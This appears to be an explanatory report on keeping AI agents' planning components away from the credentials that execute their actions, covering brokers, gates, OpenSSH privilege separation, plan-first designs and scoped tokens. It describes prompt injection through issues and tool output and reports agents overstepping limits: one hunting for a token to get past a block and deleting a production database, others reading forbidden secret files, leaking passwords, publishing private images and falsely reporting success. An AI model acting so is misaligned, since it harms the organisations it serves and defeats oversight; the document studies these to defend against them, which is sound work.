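# Separating planning agents from the credentials that execute their plans

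## Agents, credentials and the case for keeping them apart

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions that ordinary software carries out. Agents answer mail, edit code and update customer records. To access anything that belongs to someone, the software has to present a credential, which is a key, password or token that another system accepts as proof of a right to act. When an agent is separated from its credentials, the part of the system that plans never holds these secrets. A different component approves or refuses the planner's requests and carries out the ones it approves.

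The underlying rule is what security engineers call the principle of least privilege. In 1974 the computer scientist Jerome Saltzer wrote that programs and privileged users should operate with "the least amount of privilege necessary to complete the job". A backup program, for example, doesn't need to install software, so it gets no permission to do so. The rule is harder to apply to agents because an agent's next action depends on the text it has just read, so nobody can list its actions in advance.

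In practice, agents and credentials are often not kept apart. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reported that the agents people build inside customer databases and project trackers often run on employees' own credentials and bypass company controls on devices and identities. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, spent six months assessing agents that ranged from simple coding tools to always-on assistants. The exploitable ones tended to share the same failings: no control over who could use the agent, tools that would run arbitrary code, no limits on outbound connections, and secrets in plain text where the agent could read them.

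### How an agent acts

Suppose an organisation keeps its source code on a hosting service such as GitHub. One of its repositories (a repository is a project's files and their history) is public, and anyone can file an issue there, such as a bug report, question or feature request. Its other repositories are private. The organisation runs an agent that triages the issues by reading and labelling each new one, closing duplicates and posting a first reply. The agent may also read the private code to judge whether a reported bug is real.

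The harness is the program that keeps the agent running. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes how the company hosts agents for its customers, defines it as the loop that calls the model and routes the model's tool calls to the right software. When an issue arrives, the triage agent's harness builds a prompt from the organisation's instructions, a list of tools and the text of the issue. The model returns text, which may include a tool request, such as one to add the label "bug" to issue 412. The harness recognises the request and calls the matching function, which sends a message to the hosting service with a token attached. The service checks that the token is genuine, is still in force and covers labels in this repository. If it passes, the service adds the label. The harness adds the outcome to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating the process until the model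 stops requesting tools.

The planner is the part that decides what to do next. In the triage agent, it is the model working from its prompt. The planner only emits text, which other programs turn into actions, so a designer can put a check between the planner and those programs. The hosting service checks only the token. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, so the service treats a request the same way whether it came from a careful maintainer, a confused model or a thief.

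### Possession, permission and authority

People ask whether an agent "has access" to something, and the phrase runs together three conditions that a designer has to keep apart.

An agent possesses a secret when the secret is within its reach, whether in the prompt, in a file that its code can open, or in an environment variable (a named value that the operating system passes to the programs it starts). *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026), a TechRadar news story, reports a case from November 2026 in which a coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, read all the variables on the computer instead, and leaked live passwords. The story also reports that an assistant admitted leaking production passwords and HR tokens after repeatedly reading entire configuration files across ten sessions. It describes no outsider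 or break-in, only leaks of passwords that the assistant could already read.

No first-hand account of the episode has come to light, so the details rest on TechRadar alone. A vendor's interest may lie behind the anecdote, since the site also tagged the story with the name of NordLayer AI Scout, a product for monitoring how staff use AI. Udinmwen had presented the product a month earlier in *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (2026). The mechanism is better supported than the anecdote. An agent gathers source files, settings and error messages. According to Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents*, it then sends the relevant portions to a model, which usually runs on another company's computers. Reading a secret is therefore often enough to expose it. Sonar, which sells code-analysis tools, describes a test in which a project's settings file contained a decoy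 key and a decoy database password. A security researcher later found both, unredacted, in the traffic that xAI's Grok Build agent was sending to a cloud storage bucket.

Telling an agent not to read a file does not prevent it from doing so. In April 2026 the blog post *Claude Code can consume, transmit, and compromise your .env files* described a developer whose standing instructions forbade the model to read a file of local settings and passwords. The model read it anyway. The harness can also leak secrets, as it did in a separate case from November 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets a developer approve a command once and choose not to be asked again, and it saves these approvals in a settings file on the developer's machine. Secrets ended up in the file too, and some developers published it with their code. InfoQ reported in *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through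 its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) that the security firm Apiiro counted 1,122 secrets in such files in public repositories, and another 1,160 in version histories, shared settings files and saved chat transcripts.

Permission is what a component may do directly, and a component can have it without possessing a credential. If the triage agent's harness holds the token and attaches it to each labelling request after the model has produced the request, the agent may label issues even though the token never enters its prompt or files. A component can also possess a credential it has no permission to use, which is dangerous when the credential is a bearer token. An organisation can leave a powerful token on a machine and forbid the agent to use it, but the hosting service will accept the token from whoever presents it. In practice, a bearer token the agent can reach is a permission, whatever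 the organisation's policy. *AI Insider Threat* (McDaniel, 2026) makes the same point about agents with a carefully limited identity of their own, which can act as someone else entirely by using keys in settings files, logs and open command-line sessions.

Authority is wider than either. It covers everything a component can bring about, including what it can get others to do. Suppose the organisation moves all the triage agent's tokens to a broker, a component that sits between agent and service and holds the credentials. The agent now sends the broker requests in plain words or structured text. The broker holds an administrator's token and carries out any correctly formed request.

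One day the planner asks for the deletion of a private repository. The broker attaches its token and forwards the request. The hosting service finds a genuine token with an administrator's rights and deletes the repository. At no moment did the agent possess a secret, and its only permission was to send messages to the broker. It had the authority to delete the repository all the same, because the broker obeyed it. (A program that uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them is what computer scientists call a confused deputy.)

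An agent can also gain authority indirectly, in ways that an inventory of tokens would miss. If the organisation has a script that publishes a new release whenever an issue is labelled "ready", an agent that can attach labels can also publish releases. If a maintainer pastes the agent's suggested commands into a terminal without reading them, the agent's authority includes the maintainer's.

### An outsider's text, or the agent's own initiative

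Two different sequences of events can turn this authority against the organisation. In one, an outsider steers the agent through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The triage agent's job is to read text by strangers, and that text enters the same prompt as the organisation's instructions. An outsider can therefore attack by filing an issue, without special account rights or a flaw in the hosting service, if the planner treats the issue's contents as an instruction and the rest of the system acts on the planner's output.

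Engineers at Microsoft found the same pattern in different vendors' agents for reviewing proposed code changes. Software puts context from GitHub events, some of it written by untrusted users, into a prompt and treats the model's output as something to act on. The agent runs inside an automated build environment with access to secrets, repository data and tools. The triage agent closely fits this pattern. If misled, it might only attach a wrong label, but it might also copy private code into a public reply, a breach that nobody can undo.

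The other sequence involves no outsider. An agent meets an obstacle, looks for a way round it, and ends up using access that nobody meant it to have. In the best-known example, recounted in the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI*, the coding agent Cursor, using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of the company PocketOS together with its backups. According to Evoke Security's *Blameless Postmortem*, the agent was troubleshooting in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying things out, when a credential that did not match blocked its progress. It then searched for an API token, a key for giving commands to a service, so that it could continue.

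The token it used was meant only to add and remove custom web domains at Railway, the company's hosting provider. Mondoo's *5 lessons from 9 seconds AI agent deleted production database* explains that the same token could also delete production volumes, the disks that held live data. Crane, who gave the public account of the incident, said he would not have kept the token in the codebase if he had known how much it could do.

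The accounts differ in emphasis on how the agent got its access, which matters for design. The Freedom of the Press Foundation writes that the developer gave the model access to production. Evoke Security and Mondoo, which both sell security products, focus on the agent's search for a token and on how much the token covered. Both descriptions can be right, because leaving a bearer token where an agent can find it gives the agent access, and Crane gave it more access than he knew. Afterwards the agent wrote a confession that included the words "I ran a destructive action without being asked." Such confessions are poor evidence of what caused the event, though people like to quote them, because the same model writes them afterwards in answer to an accusing question.

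A related case involved no stray token. Glow's *PixelLeak*, published in September 2026, identified more than 13,000 internal images that coding agents had put on public GitHub pages, from developers at over 300 organisations. Heaton (2026) explains in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* that developers had asked their agents for before-and-after screenshots of a change. GitHub's command-line program could add text to a proposed change but not pictures, so the agents created new public repositories, put the screenshots there and linked to them. The images included customer billing records and an internal payments console. By Glow's count, 93% of the cases were under an employee's personal username, where checks on the company's own account would not find them. The agents had every permission they used, but no grasp of who else would see the pictures. Keeping the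 token from them would not have helped if a broker had created public repositories on request.

Nobody has a good figure for how often agents go beyond their brief in this way. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a security vendor's collection of failures in business use, counts 137 incidents of real-world damage and 22 in which data or secrets left their intended boundary. It also describes cases where an agent took over a developer's elevated privileges to complete a task. These counts show that such failures happen, but without the number of agents that worked without incident, they can't be turned into a rate. Controlled tests do record the total number of runs. In 122 runs of seven models with internet access, the UK's AI Security Institute found 19 out-of-scope actions, spread across 10 of the runs, as Scientific American reported.

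Trying to fix the planner requires different precautions for the two threats. A filter that looks for hostile instructions in public issues may stop some outsiders, but it does nothing about an agent that is merely stuck, because there is no hostile text to find. Training a model to be less reckless might have saved PocketOS's database, but the same model might still mistake a bug report for an order. To the hosting service, however, the two threats look the same, because in both cases a valid token arrives with a request that the organisation would not have wanted. Similarly, the American agencies CISA and NIST and the CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University all define an insider by access, as McDaniel notes, and all include unintentional harm in their definitions of insider threat. A design that limits what any request from the planner can do, whatever the reason for it, has a chance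 against both threats.

### The case for separation

Anthropic's engineers adopted such a design after first building a worse one. In the first version of their hosting service, the harness, the session record and the space where the agent's code ran all shared one container, an isolated environment with its own files. This was convenient, but it meant that code written by the model ran beside the credentials, so an injected instruction could expose them just by getting the model to read its own environment. Anyone who obtained the credentials that way could start new sessions without the old restrictions and delegate work to them.

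Anthropic's engineers made tokens unreachable from the place where the model's code runs, rather than rely on the obvious remedy of giving the agent weaker ones. They objected that a narrow token protects the organisation only if the agent can do no serious harm with it. That assumes limits on what the model can work out, and models keep improving. For many outside tools, the credentials sit in a vault, a separate program uses them when the agent makes a call, and even the harness never receives them. NVIDIA's red team likewise recommends keeping secrets out of the agent's reach with a dedicated secrets manager.

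Moving the secrets is not enough, as the example of the obedient broker showed. The broker also needs a gate, which allows a request, refuses it or refers it to someone else to decide, and an executor, which carries out allowed requests with real privileges. The argument that this arrangement protects an organisation from its own agent has five premises.

1. An agent cannot leak or reuse a secret that it cannot reach.
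2. Every privileged action passes through the broker.
3. The gate decides on grounds that the agent cannot steer.
4. What the gate allows is acceptable even from a misled agent.
5. The broker's software does what its specification requires.

The first is close to a truism, but making "cannot reach" true takes work. For the triage agent, it means keeping tokens out of the prompt, files, environment variables, logs and anything a tool returns. The TechRadar story, the forbidden settings file and the PocketOS token are all cases where a secret was within reach.

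Premise 2 rules out any way to take a privileged action without going through the broker. If the triage agent's machine can also reach the hosting service through a developer's forgotten login, requests made with that login bypass the broker's rules. A privileged action is any action that needs a right the public does not have, so reading private code counts as much as deleting it.

Premise 3 concerns the information the gate uses to make a decision. If a rule allows the triage agent to label issues only in the public repository, the executor can check the type of action and the repository name in the request it is about to carry out. But if the gate relies on the planner's explanation of why a deletion is necessary, an outsider who steers the planner can supply the grounds for approving it.

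The fourth premise concerns the content of the rules. It requires the organisation to go through everything the gate would allow and imagine that an enemy had chosen the requests, their wording and their order. A wrong label would still be acceptable, and so would a silly reply, within limits. Reading a private file and posting a public comment may each look harmless, but an agent that can do both in that order can publish the file, so the organisation has to judge sequences of requests as well as single ones.

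Premise 5 covers ordinary software faults. A gate with excellent rules gives little protection if the executor acts on a different request from the one the gate approved, or if the broker has a flaw that lets the agent access the vault.

If all five premises hold, every privileged effect the agent can bring about is one the organisation can accept, however badly the planner behaves. This is true even if a stranger controls the planner completely, or if the planner will do anything to finish its task. The planner has no secret to use or give away (premise 1), and it can cause privileged effects only through the broker (premise 2). The broker acts only on what the gate allows (premise 5), nothing the planner writes can distort the gate's decision (premise 3), and whatever the gate allows is acceptable (premise 4). Because the planner has no secret, neither the agent nor the stranger leaves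 the session with a credential that works elsewhere.

The conclusion holds even if the model is dishonest, careless or easy to fool, and a cleverer model does not weaken it as long as the premises stay true. It does not guarantee good work, since a triage agent behind a perfect broker may still mislabel every issue it reads. The argument moves the burden of trust from the planner, whose behaviour nobody can specify, to a broker, a gate and an executor, which are programs or people whose duties an organisation can write down and check.

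## Privilege separation in software and in agents

A server that lets people log in over the internet has to read whatever strangers send it. On Unix machines, such a server used to do this with the rights of the superuser, the account that may do anything, so one bug in the code that read the messages could give a stranger control of the whole computer. Long before anyone built agents, programmers addressed this problem with privilege separation, which moves trust out of large programs and into small ones. Several current agent designs derive from it.

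### What counts as privilege separation

*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) uses "privilege separation" to mean splitting one application into parts that run with different rights. The part that handles outside input has no special rights, and the operating system stops it from accessing the privileged part's memory. When it needs an operation that requires more rights, it sends a request to the privileged part, which checks the request, carries it out if it passes, and returns the result.

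Some simpler techniques have similar names. In privilege bracketing, a single process raises its rights just before an operation that needs them and lowers them right after. This shortens the time in which a bug is dangerous, but an intruder who controls the process may be able to raise the rights again. In privilege revocation, a process gives up its rights permanently. For example, a program may start as superuser to open a reserved network port and then drop those rights. A login server can't do that because it still needs them to prove its identity with a secret key whenever it and the client renew their encryption, and to open a terminal whenever a user wants one.

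A sandbox restricts, from outside, which files, addresses or system calls a program may use. Its rules don't take into account what has happened inside the program. Provos and colleagues point out that a sandbox can't detect whether a user has logged in, so it has to allow everything a logged-in user might do. Sandboxing and privilege separation work well together, but a system can have one without the other. Anthropic's first hosting design had a sandbox but no privilege separation, because it kept model-written code and credentials in the same container.

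Separation of duties is a rule about parties, originally people. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) defines it as the rule that no single party should both propose and approve a sensitive operation, and notes that it is centuries older than computing. The clerk who enters a payment doesn't sign it off. The protection comes from a second person's judgement, whereas privilege separation can work with a program that merely looks requests up in a table. Two agents that propose and approve each other's actions may satisfy the wording of the rule while both hold an administrator's token. The paper also cites an industry analysis which found that the rule degenerates when agents can route approvals through one another. (Its own architecture puts a policy gate, a privileged executor and an independent auditor behind the planner.)

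### The OpenSSH design

OpenSSH is software for logging in to a remote computer over an encrypted connection. In the older version, a separate process handled each connection and kept superuser rights until the session ended. Provos and colleagues turned that process into a monitor that starts a child process to handle network communication. Before the child reads any data from the client, it switches to an otherwise unused account and restricts its view of the file system to an empty directory where it can't create files.

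During a login, the child first needs parameters for setting up encryption. These are in a file it can't open, so the monitor looks them up and returns them. To prove the server's identity, the child sends the monitor a digest of the exchange so far. The monitor signs it with the server's private key, which never leaves the monitor, and returns the signature. Next the child passes on the user name, and the monitor reports whether that account may log in. The child then passes on the password, and the monitor reports whether it is valid.

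After a successful login, the child hands over the state of the connection and exits. The monitor then starts a new child under the user's own account, with exactly that user's rights. The new child still needs the monitor for a few things, such as opening a terminal. The monitor opens the terminal and passes it to the child, which can then use it despite having no right to open it.

The monitor accepts only the requests in a short table, and the stage of the login determines which of them are valid. At the start, only the two key exchange requests are valid. After that, the child may submit only a user name, and it may not try to authenticate until the monitor has checked the name. The child may ask for the encryption parameters only once. If it sends a request out of turn, the monitor shuts down.

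Including external libraries, 17,589 lines of code (68%) now ran without special privileges and 8,391 lines (32%) kept them. In OpenSSH's own code, about a quarter was privileged, and the monitor took up 900 lines. Provos and colleagues estimated from these counts that two thirds of future bugs would give an intruder no extra privileges. They called this a back-of-the-envelope figure because it assumes that bugs are spread fairly evenly through the code. The true share may be higher, because packet handling and decompression, which process untrusted data directly, both run without privileges.

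They also reviewed five known flaws. Three of them, in the packet-processing code, the zlib compression library and challenge-response authentication, could let a stranger become superuser without logging in. Under the new design, an intruder who used one would be confined to a child process with no rights and an empty directory. The other two, in the code for channels and for Kerberos tickets, could let a logged-in user become superuser, but would now give that user no extra rights. These conclusions are inferred from where each faulty function runs, not from a record of failed attacks. Still, some of the flaws were unknown when the design was written, and no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found the one in zlib.

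Privilege separation required modest changes to OpenSSH and had little effect on login time. Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines and added some 3,000. A login with compression took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775. OpenSSH's notes now describe privilege separation as mandatory.

Provos and colleagues said their motive was least privilege, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Most of the others fit the OpenSSH design too. Economy of mechanism means keeping protection code small enough to inspect line by line. Fail-safe defaults means granting access only by explicit permission, so that access is denied in any case the designer forgot. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* compares this to a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't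 use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency. Complete mediation means checking every access, as the monitor does with every privileged request.

Open design means protection mustn't depend on keeping the design secret, and OpenSSH publishes its source. Least common mechanism means users share as little machinery as possible, and OpenSSH gives every connection its own monitor. Psychological acceptability means people can apply the protection without effort, and someone logging in to OpenSSH notices no difference. The eighth principle, separation of privilege, sounds like privilege separation but is closer to separation of duties. It calls for a lock that needs two keys held by different people, like the one on a bank's safe-deposit box. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary also defines something very like the monitor, a "protected subsystem" that other programs can call only at designated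 entry points.

### The same conditions in an agent

Privilege separation in OpenSSH benefited from a small monitor, a narrow interface, and requests that the monitor could judge from the protocol's state. Agents have these advantages to very different degrees.

An agent with a small job can have a small monitor. A broker that adds labels to issues and posts replies need not be much longer than OpenSSH's 900 lines. But fixed rules can't always settle whether a request is reasonable. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, applies fast rules first, then uses a language model to check whether ambiguous or high-impact requests fit the user's stated goal. These requests may also require a person's confirmation. This design puts a model inside the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for a security claim to hold, and an auditor can't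 check a model by reading it the way they could check 900 lines of code.

The width of an interface depends on what its requests can bring about, not on how many types of request it has. An agent whose only tool runs shell commands has a single type of request, but can use it to do anything that its account on the machine allows. For the triage agent from the previous section, a request to attach one of ten labels is narrow, but a request to post a reply is wide because the reply can contain any text, including private code. The organisation could restrict the agent to prepared replies, but then the agent couldn't answer an unusual question.

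The hardest condition to meet is judging requests from the protocol's state. When an OpenSSH child process requests a terminal for a user, the monitor has already checked that user's password itself. In contrast, *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation relative to the user's query. An agent escalates its privileges whenever it takes an action outside the smallest set needed to fulfil the query, and the details of a tool call count as part of the action.

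The protocol's designers wrote down T(q) for a login before anyone connected, but Ji and colleagues concede that for an agent the set is "oracle-defined and often not known in advance". Whether the triage agent needs to read a certain private file depends on the bug report and on how thorough the maintainers want it to be, and two maintainers might well disagree. Ji and colleagues therefore label tools and agents with security attributes and enforce rules about which may feed into which. They also assume that agents escalate only when hostile input prompts them to, which leaves out an agent that looks for a token on its own, as the one at PocketOS did.

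Some of an agent's work can still follow a protocol. For example, a broker could keep its own record of which issues are open and allow one reply to each.

OpenSSH does not judge what people do after they log in. An intruder who takes over the second child can run any command as that user, which Provos and colleagues accept because someone logged in as that user could do so anyway. Agents do most of their work at this stage, when the organisation has already granted the rights and the open question is whether a particular use of them serves its purpose. An agent's broker can handle secrets almost exactly as OpenSSH does, using a token on the planner's behalf just as the monitor signs with a key that the child never sees. But it needs a different way of judging requests, because OpenSSH's was built to protect a computer from its users, while the broker has to protect users from software that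 acts in their name.

### Planning first

If an agent's task has no protocol, the system can write one at the start. In a plan-then-execute design, the planner produces a complete plan before the system reads any untrusted material, and another component carries it out step by step. A gate can check each request against the current step, much as OpenSSH's monitor checks requests against the stage of the login.

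*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) traces designs that separate untrusted text from privileged action back to Provos and colleagues. It writes the plan-first version as P = π(T, ∅, ∅), where the planning model π produces the plan P from the trusted material T. The two ∅ symbols mean that π receives neither the untrusted text nor the history of the task so far. Untrusted text can't change the steps in the plan, because the plan is made before the text arrives.

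*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes dividing the work between a planner, an optional verifier and an executor. The planner, usually a large model, turns the user's goal into a structured list of steps and may need no tools. The verifier, which can be a person, a second model or a set of rules, inspects the plan before any step runs. The executor receives one step at a time and has the tools for it. It can be ordinary code, a smaller model or a whole agent. If it is a model or an agent, it may be misled too, so the credentials belong one layer further down, with the broker that makes the call.

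A component may do only what both its role and the current step allow. The role sets a lasting upper limit, so a component with the role of data reader can never write or send anything, even if the plan includes such a step. The step sets a temporary limit. In an example from Del Rosario and colleagues, a plan calculates a cost and then emails the result, and the email tool is unavailable during the calculation. The triage agent's role might allow reading, labelling and replying, while the step "label issue 412" allows only the labelling tool.

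The role has to come from a person or a fixed policy. Planning first keeps an outsider's text away from the planner, but it doesn't stop an overzealous planner from writing a deletion into the plan on its own. The tools available for a task can also depend on defaults. In CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, the tools listed for a task override the agent's own longer list, but a task with no list inherits everything the agent has. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, such a task would inherit nothing.

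*SPA* (2026) brings back a component that an auditor can check, a deterministic interpreter with no model in it. Once the plan passes verification, the interpreter runs it exactly as written, including its loops and conditions. Tools can run in short-lived containers with no network, a read-only file system and a time limit.

Even when an agent's plan is fixed, untrusted data can change the content its steps handle. If the plan is to find a company's report online and email a summary to the chief executive, a hostile web page can't add a step, but it can affect what the email says.

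### When the plan has to change

Planning first suits tasks whose steps are known in advance. It suits debugging badly, because a coding agent has to change its plan when a test fails. Hu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, to compare CaMeL, a mainly plan-first design, with an undefended agent. They tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using tasks with hostile instructions planted in the tools' output. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 41.5% to 0%, but it completed 30.9% of the tasks, compared with 61.9% for the undefended agent. To save computing, Hu and colleagues allowed CaMeL three attempts at a step instead of ten, but this explains little of the gap, since CaMeL's developers had reported a completion rate of about 35%.

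There are smaller drawbacks too. Del Rosario and colleagues estimate that a single planning call for a complex task uses between 3,000 and 4,500 tokens (the chunks of text that models process and vendors bill for), and the user waits for the whole plan before anything happens. If an early step fails, much of that work may be wasted. They recommend a replanning loop, in which a model receives the goal, the plan and the outcomes so far, and writes a new plan if necessary. This makes the agent more resilient, as they say, but the outcomes can include text from web pages and files, so an instruction that came too late to influence the original plan can influence its replacement. They also suggest that the planner write fallback branches at the start, such as which tool to try if another one fails. This is safer, but it covers only the failures that someone foresaw.

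Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Kaer*, describe the dilemma. A policy that covers everything a task might need is so permissive that it hardly restricts anything. If the system instead rewrites the policy after each result, the policy depends on text that an attacker may control, and the agent is as exposed as it would be with no plan at all.

Their system, Kaer, lets plans change but limits what can influence the change. Each subtask in a plan names one agent and its permissions, which must lie within what the user has allowed for the whole task. A gateway forwards a call only if it comes from the agent whose turn it is and goes to a tool granted for that subtask. It doesn't inspect the details of the call. An agent that fails must pick the reason from a fixed list of conditions, such as "endpoint access denied" or "information not found", and the planner receives only that choice.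 The planner can then repair the plan with seven operations, such as rerunning a subtask, giving it to another agent or inserting a new one. A repair that goes beyond the user's original permissions needs the user's consent. Kaer is about as close as an agent system has come to OpenSSH's table of requests, although its trusted parts still include the planner, which is a language model.

Mallick and colleagues tested it on 14 tasks that require a change of plan. For each model, they ran each system 70 times normally and 820 times with an attacker controlling one agent in the team.

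| System | Tasks completed (gpt-5.6-sol) | Attacks blocked (gpt-5.6-sol) | Tasks completed (deepseek-v4-pro) | Attacks blocked (deepseek-v4-pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One, no defence | 91.4% | 35.0% | 84.3% | 50.1% |
| ControlValve, policy set in advance | 54.3% | 69.8% | 54.3% | 78.7% |
| Kaer with failure reports in free text | 74.3% | 75.7% | 51.4% | 72.3% |
| Kaer | 64.3% | 92.3% | 41.4% | 79.9% |

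The cleanest comparison is between the two versions of Kaer, which differ only in whether an agent reports failure from a fixed list or in free text. With gpt-5.6-sol, the fixed list lowered task completion by ten points and raised the share of attacks blocked by almost 17 points. With a third model, gpt-5.6-terra, the fixed-list version completed slightly more tasks than the free-text version. The tasks that the fixed-list version couldn't finish mostly depended on something an agent had learned along the way, such as where the data was. An agent can use the list to report that it didn't find the information, but not to tell the planner which address to try next. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from only fourteen tasks, all from the system's own developers, but the reason for the loss is clear enough to expect it elsewhere.

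Kaer also replans only when a subtask counts as failed. This happens when the agent reports a failure, or when the gateway records one because it rejected a call, a tool or model broke down, or the agent ran out of time. Otherwise, Kaer accepts the agent's output without checking it. In about a third of the failed ordinary runs with deepseek-v4-pro, every agent reported success but the result was wrong. A malicious agent can exploit the missing check by claiming success and putting its instructions in the output. Mallick and colleagues added a language model to check outputs, so the defense also depends on that model judging correctly. In runs where the malicious agent always claimed success, the added check raised the share of blocked attacks from about 87% to 96.8% with both gpt-5.6 models.

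When someone has to approve a plan, every revision needs a new review. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) models the effort of a revision as σ₀ + σ₁D, where σ₀ is the fixed effort of opening a review, σ₁ is the effort per changed action, and D measures how many actions changed. If a maintainer needs five minutes to get back into a plan and one minute to check each change, a revision with four changes takes nine minutes, and ten such revisions take an hour and a half. Better planners could leave the reviewer with more work, because the model predicts that as new plans become easier to produce, an agent that optimizes only the quality of its plan will revise it at nearly every disturbance unless the system penalizes changes.

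## Short-lived tokens with narrow scope

The component that carries out an approved step has to present a credential to the service. Security engineers usually recommend one that covers little more than that step and expires within minutes. The organisation with the triage agent, for example, could replace its administrator's token with one that can only add labels in the public repository and expires after 60 seconds. A thief who copies this token can't do much with it. However, a short lifetime does little to limit a misled agent that can keep requesting new tokens.

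### What a token contains

Programs often get their tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets an application use someone's account without knowing the password. An authorization server issues the token, and the service that holds the data checks it. Many are JSON Web Tokens, which contain a short list of fields, called claims, and the issuing server's digital signature. Editing a field invalidates the signature, so a holder can't add rights to a token.

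The token for labelling issues might have these parts:

| Part | In the triage agent's token | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The organisation's authorization server | Tokens from a server that the service doesn't trust |
| Subject | The maintainer whom the agent works for | Actions that nobody can trace to an account |
| Audience | The hosting service | Use of the token at some other service |
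| Scope | Adding labels in the public repository | Use of the maintainer's other rights |
| Expiry | 60 seconds after issue | A leaked token that works for months |
| Unique identifier | A random string | Repeated use of a token meant for one call |

These protections depend on the service. A dishonest or compromised service could try the tokens it receives on other services. Fett, Campbell and colleagues write in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* that restricting the audience can prevent this but has proved "prohibitively cumbersome" for many deployments. An identifier stops reuse only if the service remembers the ones it has already seen. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, leaves scope values and their meaning to each service, so "write" may cover one kind of change at one service and every kind at another.

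### Exchanging a broad token for a narrow one

A broker can hold a broad token and get a narrow one for each call. OAuth's procedure for this is token exchange. In an example from Jones and colleagues, a front-end service needs data from a back-end service on a user's behalf. The front end sends the user's token, which it has already received, and the back end's address to the authorization server, and proves its identity with a secret. The server checks the token and the secret, looks up its policy for the back end, and returns a new token for use there that expires after 60 seconds. The front end attaches the new token to its call.

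In the triage system, the broker would do what the front end does here, exchanging a maintainer's token for one that can only add labels. The planner must not make the exchange, because it would need the maintainer's token, which the exchange doesn't cancel. Cancelling the maintainer's token later may not cancel the new one, since the standard leaves that to each implementation. The authorization server should also require the secret, which the standard makes optional, because without it anyone who stole a token could exchange it for others.

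A request can name several services and several scopes, in which case it asks for every scope at every service. Two scopes at three services make six rights, even if the task needs only three of them. The server may grant less than the client requested, but it has to report the scope it granted. (Tokens called macaroons let their holders narrow them without going back to the issuer.)

If the new token uses impersonation, it identifies only the maintainer, and the hosting service can't tell the agent's calls from the maintainer's. If it uses delegation, it names the maintainer as the subject and the agent as the actor, so the service can log which of them acted and apply stricter rules to agents. If the agent passes the work to a second agent, the token can list both, but the service must ignore all but the current agent when it decides on access, so it can't refuse a call because an earlier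 agent is untrustworthy.

Services also need to recognise when they are dealing with an agent. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, McGuinness (2026) points out that existing specifications have no consistent way to record actors across token types or to classify them by kind.

### Assuming a role in the cloud

Cloud providers issue temporary credentials in a similar way. On Amazon's cloud, AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a user or program can take on temporarily. According to AWS's *AssumeRole*, each role has a trust policy specifying who may assume it and a permissions policy specifying what they may do. A program that assumes the role receives a temporary access key, a matching secret and a session token, which last between 15 minutes and 12 hours (one hour by default).

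The program can attach a session policy to its request. A session policy can only take rights away:

session's rights = role's rights ∩ session policy

Suppose a role allows reading and writing every folder in a company's storage, and a session policy allows reading one folder and sending email. The session can only read that folder. It can't send email, because the role doesn't allow it. The company can therefore keep one role for an agent and use session policies to limit the agent's permissions for each task.

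Session policies are optional, so this works only if a broker makes the request. An agent that made the request itself could leave the policy out and get everything the role allows. The text of the policies is also limited to 2,048 characters, and a long list of permitted files might exceed that.

### Tying a token to a key

Anyone who copies the credentials described so far can normally use them until they expire. DPoP, which Fett and colleagues specify, ties an OAuth token to a private key, so someone who copies the token can't use it without the key.

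1. The client, which is the program that wants the token, creates a private key and a matching public key.
2. The client requests a token and attaches a proof, a short message signed with the private key.
3. The authorization server checks the proof and issues a token that works only with that key.
4. For every call, the client signs a new proof. It covers the type of request, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token.
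5. The service checks that the proof is recent, fits the call and the token, and comes from the right key.

A thief who copies only the token can't use it, because they can't sign proofs. If they copy a proof as well, they can at most repeat the same type of call to the same address for a short time, and a service that records each proof's identifier can reject those repeats. Clients could also sign proofs in advance for use elsewhere. Fett and colleagues imagine a bank employee who copies such proofs to another machine to get around the bank's audit controls. Services can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value that they recently supplied.

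The proof doesn't cover the body of a request, so if the triage agent posts a reply, the proof is equally valid whether the reply thanks the reporter or contains private code. More importantly, Fett and colleagues warn that an attacker who can run code inside the client can produce new proofs for as long as the client is online, even if the hardware prevents anyone from copying the key. DPoP therefore stops a thief who has the token but can't use the key. It doesn't stop an agent that can use the key, whether an outsider has misled the agent or it misbehaves on its own.

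DPoP also requires the authorization server to issue the tied token and the service to check the proof. Posta writes in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* that GitHub's personal access tokens, ordinary API keys and the great majority of tokens for commercial online services come with no such check. Posta was writing for the makers of agentgateway, which offers the alternative of keeping credentials away from agents altogether, but readers can check the claim against the services' documentation.

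### An identity for the program

A broker has to prove its own identity before an authorization server will give it tokens. If it uses a password in a settings file, the organisation still has a long-lived secret to protect. Workload identity removes the need for that password. A workload is a piece of software deployed for a particular purpose. SPIFFE, a framework for identifying workloads, gives each one a name and a document to prove it.

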